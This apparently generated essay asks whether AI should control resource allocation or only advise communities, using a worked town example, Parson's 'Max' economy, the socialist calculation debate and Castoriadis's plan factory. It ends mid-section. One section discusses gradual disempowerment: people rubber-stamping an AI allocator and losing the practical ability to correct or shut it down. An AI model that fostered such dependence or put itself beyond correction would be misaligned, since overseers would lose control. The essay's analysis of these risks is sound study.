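# Should AI control the allocation of resources, or only inform communities that decide for themselves?

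## What it means for AI to control or to inform an allocation

Resource allocation is the division of something limited, such as money, water, care hours or building materials, among people who could all use it. Governments, firms and families have always done this through a mix of rules, bargaining, prices and habit, and some now also use software. Some programs forecast demand or rank applicants, and officials then decide. Others produce a figure that goes directly into a budget or work schedule and takes effect unless someone changes it. People disagree about whether AI should ever have that much control over an allocation, or should only inform communities that decide for themselves.

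Suppose a town has 100 hours of labour and 180 units of material to spend this month on clinic sessions and housing repairs, and can't provide as many of either as residents want. It could use the same AI system in two ways. It could connect the system to the work rota and the storeroom, so that the system assigns crews and supplies directly. Or it could use the system to list the options, which residents would then debate and vote on at a meeting.

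An *allocation* is a decision about who receives how much of a limited resource. An *allocator* is a system whose output becomes the allocation unless someone stops it. An *adviser* is a system that supplies forecasts, options or rankings that people use to decide. *Self-management* means that the people affected make the rules and decisions themselves, directly or through delegates they can recall. A town can do that with an adviser or without a computer. The *objective* is the quantity that an allocation system maximises, including the weights it puts on different people and goods.

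The same AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with software tools, can either control an allocation or only inform it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. So evidence that a system computes excellent plans doesn't settle how much power to give it, since excellent plans are also a reason to want its advice.

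### Degrees of delegation

Plenty of arrangements lie between a forecast and an order. Five degrees are enough to sort most of them:

1. The system informs. It forecasts how many roofs will leak this winter, and people draw up the plan.
2. It offers a menu, say four feasible plans, and residents pick one.
3. It recommends a single plan, which has no effect until someone approves it.
4. It decides unless overridden. The plan starts on Monday if nobody has objected by Sunday.
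5. It decides without review, and nobody has the means to change the result.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of software that keeps computer services running, has a usable test for placing a real system on such a scale. A system's place depends on the strongest thing it does without a new human decision, regardless of its model size or how fluently it writes. A program that chooses its own diagnostic queries but can't change anything still has no authority to act. In the town's case, the test puts the important boundary between recommending a plan and deciding unless overridden. If the council forgets to meet, a plan with a Sunday deadline goes ahead anyway, while a recommendation is not carried out.

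The power to override an AI's allocation afterwards gives people less control when the allocation is hard to undo. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, classes an automated lending decision as "human-on-the-loop" if a person can override it afterwards, and as out of the loop if nobody can. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025), a paper on AI in government, cites predictive policing platforms that set patrol allocations autonomously. Once a patrol has spent the night in one neighbourhood, an override can change only later patrols.

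An AI that only advises can still have *agenda power*, the influence that comes from choosing which options others may see or vote on. If every plan it lists includes at least thirty repairs, the residents who wanted a bigger clinic instead have no plan to vote for.

A recommendation can become a decision without anyone changing the rules. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal (such as a boss or a board) has the formal right to choose a project, and an agent proposes one. The principal is informed about the projects with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent is informed, she approves his proposal, because she might pick something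 worse on her own. The agent therefore gets his way with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If a town committee had time to study only one plan in ten, and a program always had the figures it needed, the committee would approve the program's plan unexamined nine times in ten.

The committee rubber-stamps the AI's recommendations even though its members are neither lazy nor gullible. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are grounds to doubt it, would make this worse, but the rubber-stamping happens without it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, and a council that must decide several hundred allocations in one evening faces both.

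How much this matters depends on a second quantity in the model, congruence, which measures how well the agent's favourite project serves the principal. The agents in the paper are people with careers and perks to protect. Software has neither, so the equivalent for the town is how closely the weights in the program match those residents would choose. If they match closely, rubber-stamping does little harm and saves the committee a lot of time, but a committee that never studies the plans will have trouble knowing whether they do.

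One can also measure this transfer of power from the public's side. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) grades decisions about AI by how far an authority has handed them to a democratic process. At level zero, the authority decides alone. At level one, the public's conclusions inform the authority, and at level two they take effect unless it amends or vetoes them by a procedure set in advance. From level three on, they are binding. At level four, binding processes start automatically when an agreed condition occurs, and at level five the public also controls when and how these processes happen. The paper is about rules for AI companies and regulators, but its scale also fits towns quite well. A town meeting that casts binding votes on questions picked by the mayor's office reaches level three. Full self-management needs something close to level five. An AI system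 that surveys residents before it allocates resources leaves them at level one, because they only advise it.

### Four powers that the debate merges

All these scales mostly track who picks the plan. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to using a single scale. The best known, ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. Shneiderman, a computer scientist, puts automation and human control on separate axes. Surgical robots and airbags are both highly automated, but the robot lets the surgeon cut more precisely, while the airbag leaves the driver no control because there is no time for any. Few allocations have to be made that quickly, and a monthly plan for clinic hours can usually wait for a meeting.

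Control over an allocation can be divided into four powers, which different parties can hold: setting the objective, supplying the data, choosing the allocation, and stopping or reversing it. In one town, the council might set the objective by deciding how much weight each goal gets, the clinic and the housing office might report what each service uses, an AI program might choose the plan, and residents might keep a veto. It would be misleading to call this town "run by AI", or to call it self-managed without asking who set the weights.

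In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) divide decisions into four steps: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing among them), implementation and monitoring. Managers of a large company don't bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions. Fama and Jensen argue that such organisations survive partly because the people who propose and carry out decisions are not the ones who ratify and monitor them. An AI allocator bears none of the consequences, so the same reasoning would give ratification and monitoring to someone else. Where a few people hold the relevant knowledge and also live with the results, Fama and Jensen think it efficient to let them handle all four steps. A tenants' association spending its own repair fund seems close to this case.

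The analogy fails in one respect, because a town can't take its objective as settled. Fama and Jensen studied private organisations, where decisions are supposed to serve whoever has the claim to the net cash flow. They could therefore take the objective as given, so they didn't include setting it among their four steps.

The usual safeguard, a person who reviews the output, is also weakest here. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls reliance on it the "oversight fallacy". Many troubling outcomes, he argues, come from systems that work exactly as their designers intended, and the reviewer sees the results after other people have set the goals, the data and the trade-offs. Santoro, a professor of management, wants limits set earlier on what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone, and when officials must review it or shut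 it down. These limits correspond fairly closely to the four powers. His main illustration is an invented city, so the essay explains how the failure could happen but not how often it does.

The power to stop needs one more distinction. A council that can switch the program off has a form of *human oversight*, the arrangements by which people monitor, correct, override or shut down an automated system. A tenant whose roof didn't make the list needs something else: to learn the reasons, challenge them and have the decision changed. That is *contestability*, and a town can easily have an off switch and no contestability. (The law has its own tests for when an output counts as a decision that a person can challenge.)

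### The clinic and the repairs

The town's problem is small enough to solve by hand. A clinic session takes 1 hour of labour and 3 units of material. A repair takes 2 hours and 2 units. Write *x* for the number of sessions and *y* for the number of repairs. The plan has to satisfy

*x* + 2*y* ≤ 100 (labour)

3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 180 (material)

and neither number can be negative. This is a linear programme, the kind of problem for which Leonid Kantorovich invented a method in the Soviet Union. As *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016) points out, the method works for arbitrary objectives under whatever constraints apply. The word "arbitrary" matters a great deal here.

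Because the limits and the scoring are linear, at least one corner of the set of possible plans is always a best plan. Apart from doing nothing, the corners are 60 sessions and no repairs, 40 sessions and 30 repairs, and 50 repairs and no sessions. If each session and each repair counts for one point, these plans score 60, 70 and 50. The best plan is therefore 40 sessions and 30 repairs, which uses every hour and every unit.

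With one more hour of labour, 101 in total, the best plan is 39.5 sessions and 30.75 repairs (the fractions are averages over several months), for a score of 70.25. The gain of 0.25 is labour's *shadow price*, the amount the objective rises with one more unit of a scarce resource. An extra unit of material instead would also add 0.25, with 40.5 sessions and 29.75 repairs. Because a shadow price measures the gain in the total, it can be positive even when patients lose out. Here, the extra hour of labour slightly reduces the number of clinic sessions.

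Changing the weights changes which plan scores highest. If a repair counts three times as much as a session, the same three plans score 60, 130 and 150, so the third plan wins and the clinic closes. If a session counts four times as much as a repair, they score 240, 190 and 50, so the first plan wins and nobody gets a repair.

| Points per session | Points per repair | Best plan | Left unused | Shadow price of labour | Shadow price of material |
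|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 sessions, 30 repairs | nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 50 repairs | 80 units of material | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 60 sessions | 40 hours of labour | 0 | 1.33 |

The computation is the same and correct each time, but the weights determine who is served. They also determine the shadow price of labour, the value of one more hour, which is 0.25, 1.5 or zero. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns managers against the usual reading of this figure as the most they should pay for another unit, since the objective may already include some of the cost. The town has a more basic reason to be careful, because a council that hires staff based on a shadow price has accepted the weights behind it, possibly without seeing them.

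The economist Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, defines AI as systems that maximise a measurable objective. He argues that their uses are typically controversial because people disagree about the objective, not because the system failed to reach it. The town fits this argument well up to a point, but data errors can also change its plan. Suppose the housing office records three hours per repair when the true figure is two. With equal weights, the plan shifts to roughly 49 sessions and 17 repairs, so thirteen households lose a repair even though the objective hasn't changed. A community that had complete control over its weights could still suffer from such errors.

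The weights usually don't have to be exact. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general rule that small changes in the weights don't change the best plan. In the town, 40 sessions and 30 repairs remains best as long as a repair counts for between two-thirds of a session and two sessions, so residents who put it at 0.8 and residents who put it at 1.5 would favor the same plan. But at 1.9 the clinic holds 40 sessions, and at 2.1 it holds none. Someone who answers "about double" on a survey has no way of knowing that the clinic's sessions depend on the answer.

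That looks like a strong argument for letting people see the plans before they set the weights, and showing them the plans is an adviser's job. Residents might then prefer to add a rule, such as a minimum of 20 sessions whatever the weights are. If a repair is worth three points, the best plan under that rule is 20 sessions and 40 repairs, and the score falls from 150 to 140. Residents can't use the program to decide whether keeping the clinic open is worth those ten points, because the points come from the weights in dispute.

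### Who should hold the powers

Supporters of delegation point out that an allocation with two services and two resources can be worked out on paper, but a real city has thousands of each, and they change by the hour. Even Santoro, who distrusts the arrangement, says city systems are valuable for their integration and adaptation, which they would lose if they waited for a vote at every step. In the modest form of this position, people set the objective and the system decides the rest. A bolder form would let the system infer the objective too, from what people do or say they want, and the jump between 1.9 and 2.1 would then happen inside the program.

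Others want communities to decide, with AI helping them see the choices. Kasy argues that the people whom an algorithmic decision affects should have a say over its objective, perhaps through panels drawn by lot or through votes that people can delegate to one another. Giving people that say is compatible with letting a machine pick the plan. Defenders of self-management usually want communities to pick the plan too, and some value self-government for its own sake. But it takes time, and a tired assembly can end up studying only a few of the plans it approves.

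The market position rejects both. New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* summarises the argument, made by Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek from the 1920s on, that without prices planners can't keep up with changing tastes and supplies. The argument rests on Hayek's *knowledge problem*, the claim that the knowledge needed to allocate well is scattered, local and partly unspoken, so no central planner can hold it. Kasy answers that individual property rights can't govern AI, because a firm can use some people's data to predict things about everyone else. Kasy also argues that conflicts over distribution need negotiation. In the town, a market would also set weights for sessions and repairs, but it would base them on what residents can pay rather than on a vote.

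The distinction is hard to take further in the abstract, but four questions help with an actual arrangement. The first is who set the goals, and whether the people living with the result had any part in that. The second is who decided, which in practice depends on what would have happened if no person had acted. The third is who could refuse, and whether that included the household without a roof as well as the council. The fourth is how anyone found the errors. In the town, somebody would have to notice that a repair takes two hours when the file lists three.

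## An economy directed by AI

In *Max*, Parson (2020), who teaches environmental law at UCLA, asks whether an AI system could run a whole economy better than markets do. "Max" is his name for the system. As a thought experiment, he assumes that Max has unlimited computing power, so that nobody can dismiss the idea because the calculations are too large, and then works through what else would have to be true for this to work. He doesn't assume that Max has all the data it needs, and he considers data the weakest part of the scheme.

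### What Max would control

Max would direct production but not consumption. Parson doesn't like being told what to consume, and he also thinks people's free choices are Max's best source of information about what they want. Goods remain scarce, so shoppers still have money and a limited budget. Some people still work, though far fewer than today. Firms still exist, and human or AI managers run them internally. Max operates on the dealings between firms, and between firms and their customers.

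Parson considers three ways an AI could direct an economy. One, Quantity Max, works like an old-fashioned planning ministry, setting each firm's inputs and output. With unlimited computing power, it can make all the deliveries match. Parson still rejects it because managers have information about their own plants that Max lacks, which leaves them free to cut quality, skim off materials or mistreat their staff. More computing power wouldn't change their motives. Max could issue tighter orders, but then there would be little point in having managers.

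Price Max sets the price of every good and lets firms decide what to buy and make. Managers whose firms keep some of the profit now have a reason to look for cheaper inputs and better methods. But to find prices at which supply equals demand, Max must somehow get all the information that buyers and sellers reveal when they trade, so it might as well let them trade.

That leads Parson to prefer a version called Pigovian Max, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm outsiders. The buyer and seller agree on a price, and Max adds a tax or subsidy at the till. If a sack of fertiliser sells for $50 and its run-off does $15 of damage downstream, the farmer pays $65. Max would also take the extra profit, or *rent*, that a firm earns because it has no real competitors.

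Max could set these adjustments separately for every transaction. It could charge poor buyers less and pay poor sellers more, so that each purchase slightly reduced inequality. It could also penalise employers who make their workers miserable. Parson asks what would then stop it from taxing grumpy people, or people whose religion the majority dislikes.

Somebody has to decide what Max maximises. Parson reduces this to four numbers: how much extra weight the worse-off get, how much the future counts relative to the present, how much risk to accept, and how much consumption counts relative to things like a clean environment. A legislature or a jury of citizens drawn by lot could vote on them. People would set the objective, firms and shoppers would supply most of the data, and Max would adjust the prices that steer the allocation. The power to stop or reverse a decision is the least developed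 part of the design. Parson asks for explanations, independent review, and correction or compensation where warranted, but he doesn't say how these would work for millions of prices a day.

A voter who picks a national figure for inequality is even less likely than the town's residents to know which services depend on it, even though there are only four numbers to choose. Parson worries more about capture, because anyone who could tilt the objective even slightly would gain more than any monopolist, and Max's apparent neutrality might hide the change.

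He concludes that Pigovian Max is plausible, given his assumptions, but declines to say whether it would do more good than harm. He also admits that it looks more like a very thorough regulator than a replacement for the market.

### Mises, Lange and Hayek

Parson's move from quotas to prices, and then to corrections of market prices, partly conceded an argument that Ludwig von Mises began in 1920. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarises it: without private ownership of the means of production, capital goods such as machines have no genuine market prices, and a central planner can't allocate them efficiently. Suppose a ministry must choose between a dam, which takes a lot of concrete, and a coal plant, which takes a lot of labour every year. It can't compare their total costs by adding tonnes of concrete to hours of labour. In a market, firms bid for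 both, which gives each a price in money, but nobody bids for concrete if the state owns every cement works.

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, answered in the 1930s that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. The board announces a price for steel. If firms order 120 tonnes at a price of 10 and the mills offer only 100, the board raises the price. If orders and supply both come to 110 tonnes at a price of 11, the board keeps that price. It never needs to know why anyone wants steel. Parson accepts that this removes the barrier in principle. Shadow prices support the same conclusion, since a computer can derive them from an objective and a list of limits without any market.

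Lange left consumer goods and labour to ordinary markets. Critics on the left complained that his scheme didn't guarantee equality or democratic participation, while critics on the right asked why managers would follow the board's rules. Price Max is roughly Lange's board with a better computer and a wider remit, and the question about managers still applies to it. Parson thinks setting prices instead of quotas removes many, but not all, of the incentive problems.

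In 1945, Hayek set out the knowledge problem. A board that could solve the equations still wouldn't have the right numbers to put into them. A baker sells yesterday's muffins at half price because she can see how many are left. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economise without having to learn the cause. Lange's last reply, published in 1967 after his death, was that computers had made the problem easy. Parson doesn't think the two sides could have settled this, since both were guessing about future technology. Two experiments that might have helped, Kantorovich's methods in Soviet planning and Project Cybersyn in Chile, ended for political reasons before anyone had tested them properly.

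AI weakens some parts of Hayek's argument much more than others. The volume of arithmetic looks like the easiest obstacle to overcome. Scattered records are also less of an obstacle than they were, because firms now collect data from sensors, machines and accounts, and companies such as Amazon already coordinate huge operations by algorithm. Skills that people can't put into words are a harder problem. Parson assumes that better sensors and penalties for false reports would keep it manageable, but concedes that others may dispute this. The hardest problem is knowledge that nobody has yet, such as whether customers would like a product that no one sells. Max could encourage firms to try small variations and watch the results, but Parson expects this to work better for new designs than for new technologies.

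Pigovian Max avoids much of the difficulty by letting people trade first, but faces it again when setting taxes. Nobody buys or sells damage from run-off, so Max has to estimate it from scientific evidence and surveys. Parson replies that regulators already rely on similarly crude estimates, which Max could at worst copy. That seems a fair answer for fertiliser but a much weaker one for unhappy workers. Traders who know that a tax or subsidy is coming may also bargain differently, so Max's use of market prices may itself make them less informative.

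Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, a pro-market reply that discusses Max by name, objects that such plans ignore how property, prices and profit generate information. Pigovian Max keeps private property and bargained prices, so the objection is strongest on profit. A firm that makes a fortune from a new product may have exploited a monopoly or discovered something nobody else knew, and Max has to determine which before it takes the money. Parson suggests paying inventors prizes instead, but then Max has to judge what each invention is worth, which is part of what profit was supposed to reveal.

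### When local knowledge can be moved

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn Hayek's argument into a model of ownership, which helps show what AI would have to change for central control to work better than local control. In a café chain, for example, the headquarters and two local managers first settle who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and at the end they divide the proceeds. Ownership affects what each could earn if the others walked away, and so how much effort is worth making.

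The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each person the average of what they add across every order in which the three could join. For a manager, this puts a weight of 1/3 on what her effort adds when all three cooperate, 1/6 on what it adds when she works only with headquarters, and 1/2 on what it adds when she works alone. (The two managers can't team up without headquarters.)

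The variable *v* is what a little more effort adds when she works with headquarters and only her own café is involved. The *coordination gain*, λ, multiplies *v* when headquarters directs both cafés together. *Local autonomy*, α, is the share of *v* that she could still get by running her café alone.

In Hayek's case, the first manager can't pass on her knowledge. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, the second is useless to it without the second manager's knowledge, so owning both brings no coordination gain when headquarters works with the first manager alone. Central ownership therefore doesn't improve headquarters' incentives, and it removes the part of the first manager's reward that came from being able to work independently. Local ownership produces more in total, however large λ might otherwise have been.

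Now suppose AI can turn what she knows into data that headquarters can own along with the café. The part of her incentive that depends on ownership is then

central ownership: (1/6)λ*v*

local ownership: (1/6)*v* + (1/2)α*v*

Multiplying both by 6/*v* shows that central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters' own incentive is never weaker under central ownership, so above this threshold central control produces more in total. If she could get a fifth of the value on her own, α is 0.2 and the threshold is 1.6, which means joint direction would have to make her effort more than 60% more productive. Below the threshold, central control may or may not produce more, depending on how much headquarters' own effort matters.

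Headquarters also has to keep track of what it owns. For *N* identical cafés, of which it can process only *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten cafés, α at 0.2 and a headquarters that can process five, central control is better only if the coordination gain exceeds about 2.49. If AI lets headquarters process all ten, that threshold falls to about 1.24. AI can therefore favour central control in two ways, by making local knowledge transferable and by raising the amount one centre can handle.

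Some firms moved in this direction long before current AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said that the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". The case shows that a company can centralise such decisions, but it is weaker evidence about a whole economy, because people have not agreed on what a plan for the economy should achieve.

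Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why decisions might stay local even so. People still read faces and handle objects better than machines in some settings, and AI does worse on rare cases for which it has little data. Signals take time to travel, so a system on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Even AI agents would face events that no contract covered. Laws may require human decisions, and people may simply want a human judge or therapist. AI can also give local managers information that only headquarters used to have. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig nevertheless expect most of these limits to shrink as AI improves, and predict significantly more centralisation overall.

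The model measures total surplus, so it doesn't measure whether people in a café or a town would accept the result. λ also depends on the objective, so a town would have to agree on the objective's weights before anyone could tell whether central control had passed the threshold.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, disagreed with both the AI planners and Hayek's defenders. Against the planners, he cited the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argued that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so giving him better data would not have prevented the famine. Acemoglu also doubted that a language model could capture the kind of local knowledge that Hayek said could never enter into statistics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are more optimistic and expect AI to extract a good deal of unspoken know-how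 from recordings and other records of people at work.

He replied to Hayek's defenders that markets may no longer keep information decentralised. Google and Microsoft were leading the development of AI, and both were in the business of centralising information. Anyone who wants decentralisation for Hayek's reasons might therefore have to accept regulation that Hayek's followers have usually opposed.

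### A simulation that the planner won

It would help to run a planner and a market on the same economy and compare them. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, examines a program that does this with invented economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner sees demand with some error. It then calculates how much each sector must produce, using the equation

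*x* = *Ax* + *d*

where *x* is total output, *d* is what final users want, and *A* records how much each sector needs from the others. (Making more bread takes more flour, which takes more electricity.)

In the ordinary market, firms respond to expected profit, and prices rise wherever demand exceeds supply. A second design, the "meta-market", adds smoother prices and larger reserves against shortages. A separate part of the program scores all three designs on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, pollution and violations of rights, using 25 random sets of weights.

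| System | Mean welfare loss, ten economies | Unmet essential demand in a fuel shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.1018 | 0.0767 |
| Meta-market | 0.2679 | 0.6721 |
| Ordinary market | 0.3072 | 0.7806 |

Lower is better in both columns. The planner also beat the meta-market in five further economies and in five searches for conditions that would make it lose. Because the planner won every time, Fernández Salguero looks for advantages built into the comparison, and he finds several.

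The program assigns firms to sectors at random and never lets new ones enter. In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors, or 40.7%, had no firm at all. This is close to the expected number, 150 × (149/150)^140, or about 59, because each firm misses a given sector with probability 149/150. The planner sets a target for every sector. The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so no search could have found an abuse.

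The fuel shortage test is just as lopsided. A special rule makes the planner raise essential supplies towards 94% of demand when capacity allows, and the scoring rewards doing so. Neither market has rationing or emergency procurement, so the comparison mostly measures the rule's effect. A market with a similar rule might do much better.

The most serious flaw for Hayek's argument is that the program gives the planner the production network, every sector's capacity and a summary of hidden local conditions, which assumes away most of the knowledge problem. Fernández Salguero wants a new version in which planners and firms face the same production network, each learns only what someone in its position could learn, and firms can enter empty sectors. The current version does support a narrower point. A run of the core calculation for 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second, so the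 size of the equations is a poor argument against planning.

### One objective, many agents

Central calculation and decentralised decisions can also produce the same plan. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) considers an economy in which no human makes or manages anything. The economy's objective is to maximise consumption, with each good weighted by the price consumers pay for it. Many separate processes use up some goods and produce others. Some goods, such as engines that go only into cars, are never sold to consumers and so have no consumer price.

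McAllester applies a result of Kantorovich's called *duality*. A plan is optimal, in the sense used here, if no small feasible change would raise the objective. This is true exactly when there are shadow prices for the goods that never reach consumers at which every running process breaks even and no idle process could make a profit. A separate AI agent could therefore run each process, knowing only the prices and its own inputs and outputs.

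In the town with equal weights, where labour and material both have a shadow price of 0.25, a clinic session costs 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 = 1 point and earns 1 point, so it breaks even. If repairs count triple, labour's shadow price rises to 1.5, and a session costs 1.5 points but still earns 1. An agent in charge of the clinic would then close it without any order from the centre.

The result has limits that McAllester acknowledges. It tests only small changes, so a plan can pass even when a larger change would improve it. Real production isn't linear, and consumer prices shift as output changes, so the system would have to keep measuring them. He also asks whether the adjustments might drift away from what people want. He sets fairness aside. Purchases work like votes in his economy, but rich people have more votes, and he notes that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the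 same basic income.

Decentralised computation does not guarantee self-management. A city could give every neighbourhood its own AI agent and still leave residents with no say over the objective or the rules. If all the agents follow shadow prices derived from one objective, they will carry out that objective locally. Conversely, one central computer can do the calculations for people who vote on the plan, as in a proposal by the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis. People govern such an economy if they can change the weights in the objective, whether it runs on one machine or many.

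### Correcting an allocator that people depend on

If an AI system had run an economy for twenty years and planned better than any ministry, would people still be able to change its objective or switch it off, even if they had kept the legal right to do so?

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even incremental AI development could slowly erode people's influence over the systems that run society, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Existing trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability.

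The café model suggests how this might happen. Each transfer of control to headquarters can raise total output, so each looks sensible when proposed. After enough transfers, few people know how to run a café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralisation can weaken people's incentives to build their skills. People would also lose leverage. Workers can refuse to work when production needs them, but in Parson's economy far fewer people have jobs, and most depend on an income that some other system must provide.

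Oversight would also weaken, for the reason Aghion and Tirole give. A legislature that could study only one in ten thousand of Max's prices would in effect approve the rest without examining them. Switching Max off would be a poor remedy if doing so disrupted that week's food deliveries.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a weakness, since a long interruption could give people time to notice the problem and rebuild their own capacity. But dependence would still be a danger, because an economy can rely on a system that never improves again if everyone who knew how to do the work without it has retired.

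Another reply is that nobody can override a market either, and its results often come from no one's decision. Parson notes that an AI allocator would bring such results under deliberate control, and perhaps make someone accountable for them. A legislature could revise Max's four numbers, but it can't vote on the forces behind a housing bubble. This seems to me a serious advantage of Max, provided the four numbers really govern what it does.

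People may also be able to check a plan that they could never have devised. Using duality, an auditor who has the shadow prices can check the processes one at a time, confirming that each one in use breaks even and that no idle one would make a profit. This takes far less ability than finding the plan. But the auditor takes the weights and the data as given, and so would miss errors in either. Residents are better placed to catch those errors, as long as someone has to respond to what they report.

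Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, wants no single government, company or AI system to be in charge, rather than relying on correcting a single allocator. His essay *All Watched Over* (2026) responds to a tentative suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI systems might one day give out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Barak finds this close to a benevolent dictatorship. He expects AI to become far more intelligent than humans, but denies that this settles who should rule. He wants developers to build in a division of power from the start, because he doubts that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future.

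The essay doesn't set out a mechanism, and Barak concedes that AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive, which favours the few who can afford them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model adds an economic pressure in the same direction. Where coordination gains are large, dividing control would reduce output, and Barak accepts that societies must trade efficiency and safety against autonomy. It is hard to say how much a community should give up without knowing how likely a central allocator is to go wrong, and nobody has run one at this scale.

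Max's mistakes could be easier to correct if its scope were narrower. Parson says that Max's authority over its transactions must be exclusive, because black markets would undo its prices. People would then have no rival system to compare it with, and could easily mistake a mediocre plan for the best available. He also sketches a smaller version, Capital Max, which would direct only investment and could work alongside private investors. If its projects kept doing worse by the public's own measures, people could see that and send the money elsewhere.

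## A planned economy in which the computer calculates and people vote

Parson would have people vote on four numbers and let an AI system work out the rest. In 1957 the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis proposed a different split, in which people vote on complete plans and a computer only works out what each plan would require. He wrote in French, as P. Chaulieu, just after the suppression of the workers' councils that had sprung up in Hungary in 1956. Solidarity (1972), a libertarian socialist group in London, published an English version, *Workers' Councils and the Economics of a Self-Managed Society*. (Libertarian socialists want common ownership without rule by a party or a state bureaucracy.)

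Castoriadis thought that Western companies and Soviet ministries were flawed in the same basic way, because a few people gave orders and everyone else carried them out. He wanted the people who do the work to run it, through assemblies at each workplace and councils of delegates whom they could recall at any time. But a modern economy needs coordination across thousands of products, which looks like a job for specialists. He proposed putting these specialists in one more workplace, the *plan factory*, with no authority over the others.

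### How the plan factory works

The plan factory needs data first. Local councils keep an inventory of the equipment and stocks in their area. Councils for each industry supply *technical coefficients*, the amounts of one product that go into making another, such as coal per tonne of steel. They also report how much new equipment their industry would need to expand.

The computer then traces the knock-on effects. Suppose that a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, that a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for mining equipment, and that people want 95 tonnes of steel for everything else. If *s* is steel output and *c* is coal output, then

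*s* = 95 + 0.1*c*

*c* = 0.5*s*

The answer is 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal, because the mines use 5 tonnes of steel. Castoriadis estimated that the computers of his day could handle about 100 sectors and that perfect accuracy would take about a thousand. Fernández Salguero's test suggests that speed is no longer the obstacle.

Planning starts in the workplaces. Assemblies discuss what they could produce in the coming period, and their councils send proposals to the plan factory. Its staff point out which proposals conflict or would have unintended effects elsewhere, and combine the rest into several achievable plans. Each plan has to state what it would require of every industry and, as far as possible, every workplace. It also gives the hours everyone would work, the initial level of consumption, the amounts for public services and investment, and the rate at which consumption would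 then grow. The assemblies debate the plans and can send back counter-proposals, in which case the staff calculate again. Finally, the assemblies decide by simple majority vote.

A refrigerator factory would then receive a target for the year, along with the metal, power and machines to meet it. Its workers would decide how to organise the job. In a plant of 5,000 to 10,000 people, a council of 30 to 50 delegates would coordinate the different shops. The delegates would keep their ordinary jobs, and the general assembly could reverse the council's decisions. The workers couldn't set their own target, though, or insist on any machine they liked. Castoriadis pointed out that if every factory could choose its own supplies, every factory would be setting the output of all the others.

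### What the centre may not decide

The staff of the plan factory may decide only how to organise their own work, not what the targets should be. Castoriadis didn't think a better computer would change this. He put an "electronic super-computer" in the same category as an enlightened bureaucracy, because the main choice in any plan is how much to consume now and how much to invest, and he thought no formula could settle that.

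Some invented figures show what he meant. Suppose that investing three units adds one unit to yearly output. A society that invests 12% of its output grows by 4% a year and starts by consuming 88 units out of 100. If it invests 24%, it grows by 8% a year but starts by consuming only 76. Consumption under the second plan overtakes the first in the fourth year and stays ahead. The computer can calculate when this happens, but whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the person, and someone aged eighty might reasonably vote differently from someone aged twenty.

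Castoriadis didn't want the majority to decide everything either, such as how many shirts or radios to make. He saw no reason to deprive 40% of the population of something they wanted because the other 60% preferred something else. The plan would fix the total for private consumption, and people would spend their equal wages as they liked. If shoppers bought more radios than expected, stocks would fall, the price would rise for a while, and factories would make more until the price came back down. Equal wages are important here because they give everyone the same influence over what the factories make.

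### Three plans out of forty-one

In the town with 100 hours of labour and 180 units of material, the plan factory would publish something like this:

| Plan | Clinic sessions | Repairs | Labour left over | Material left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 60 | 0 | 40 hours | none |
| Mixed | 40 | 30 | none | none |
| Repairs | 0 | 50 | none | 80 units |

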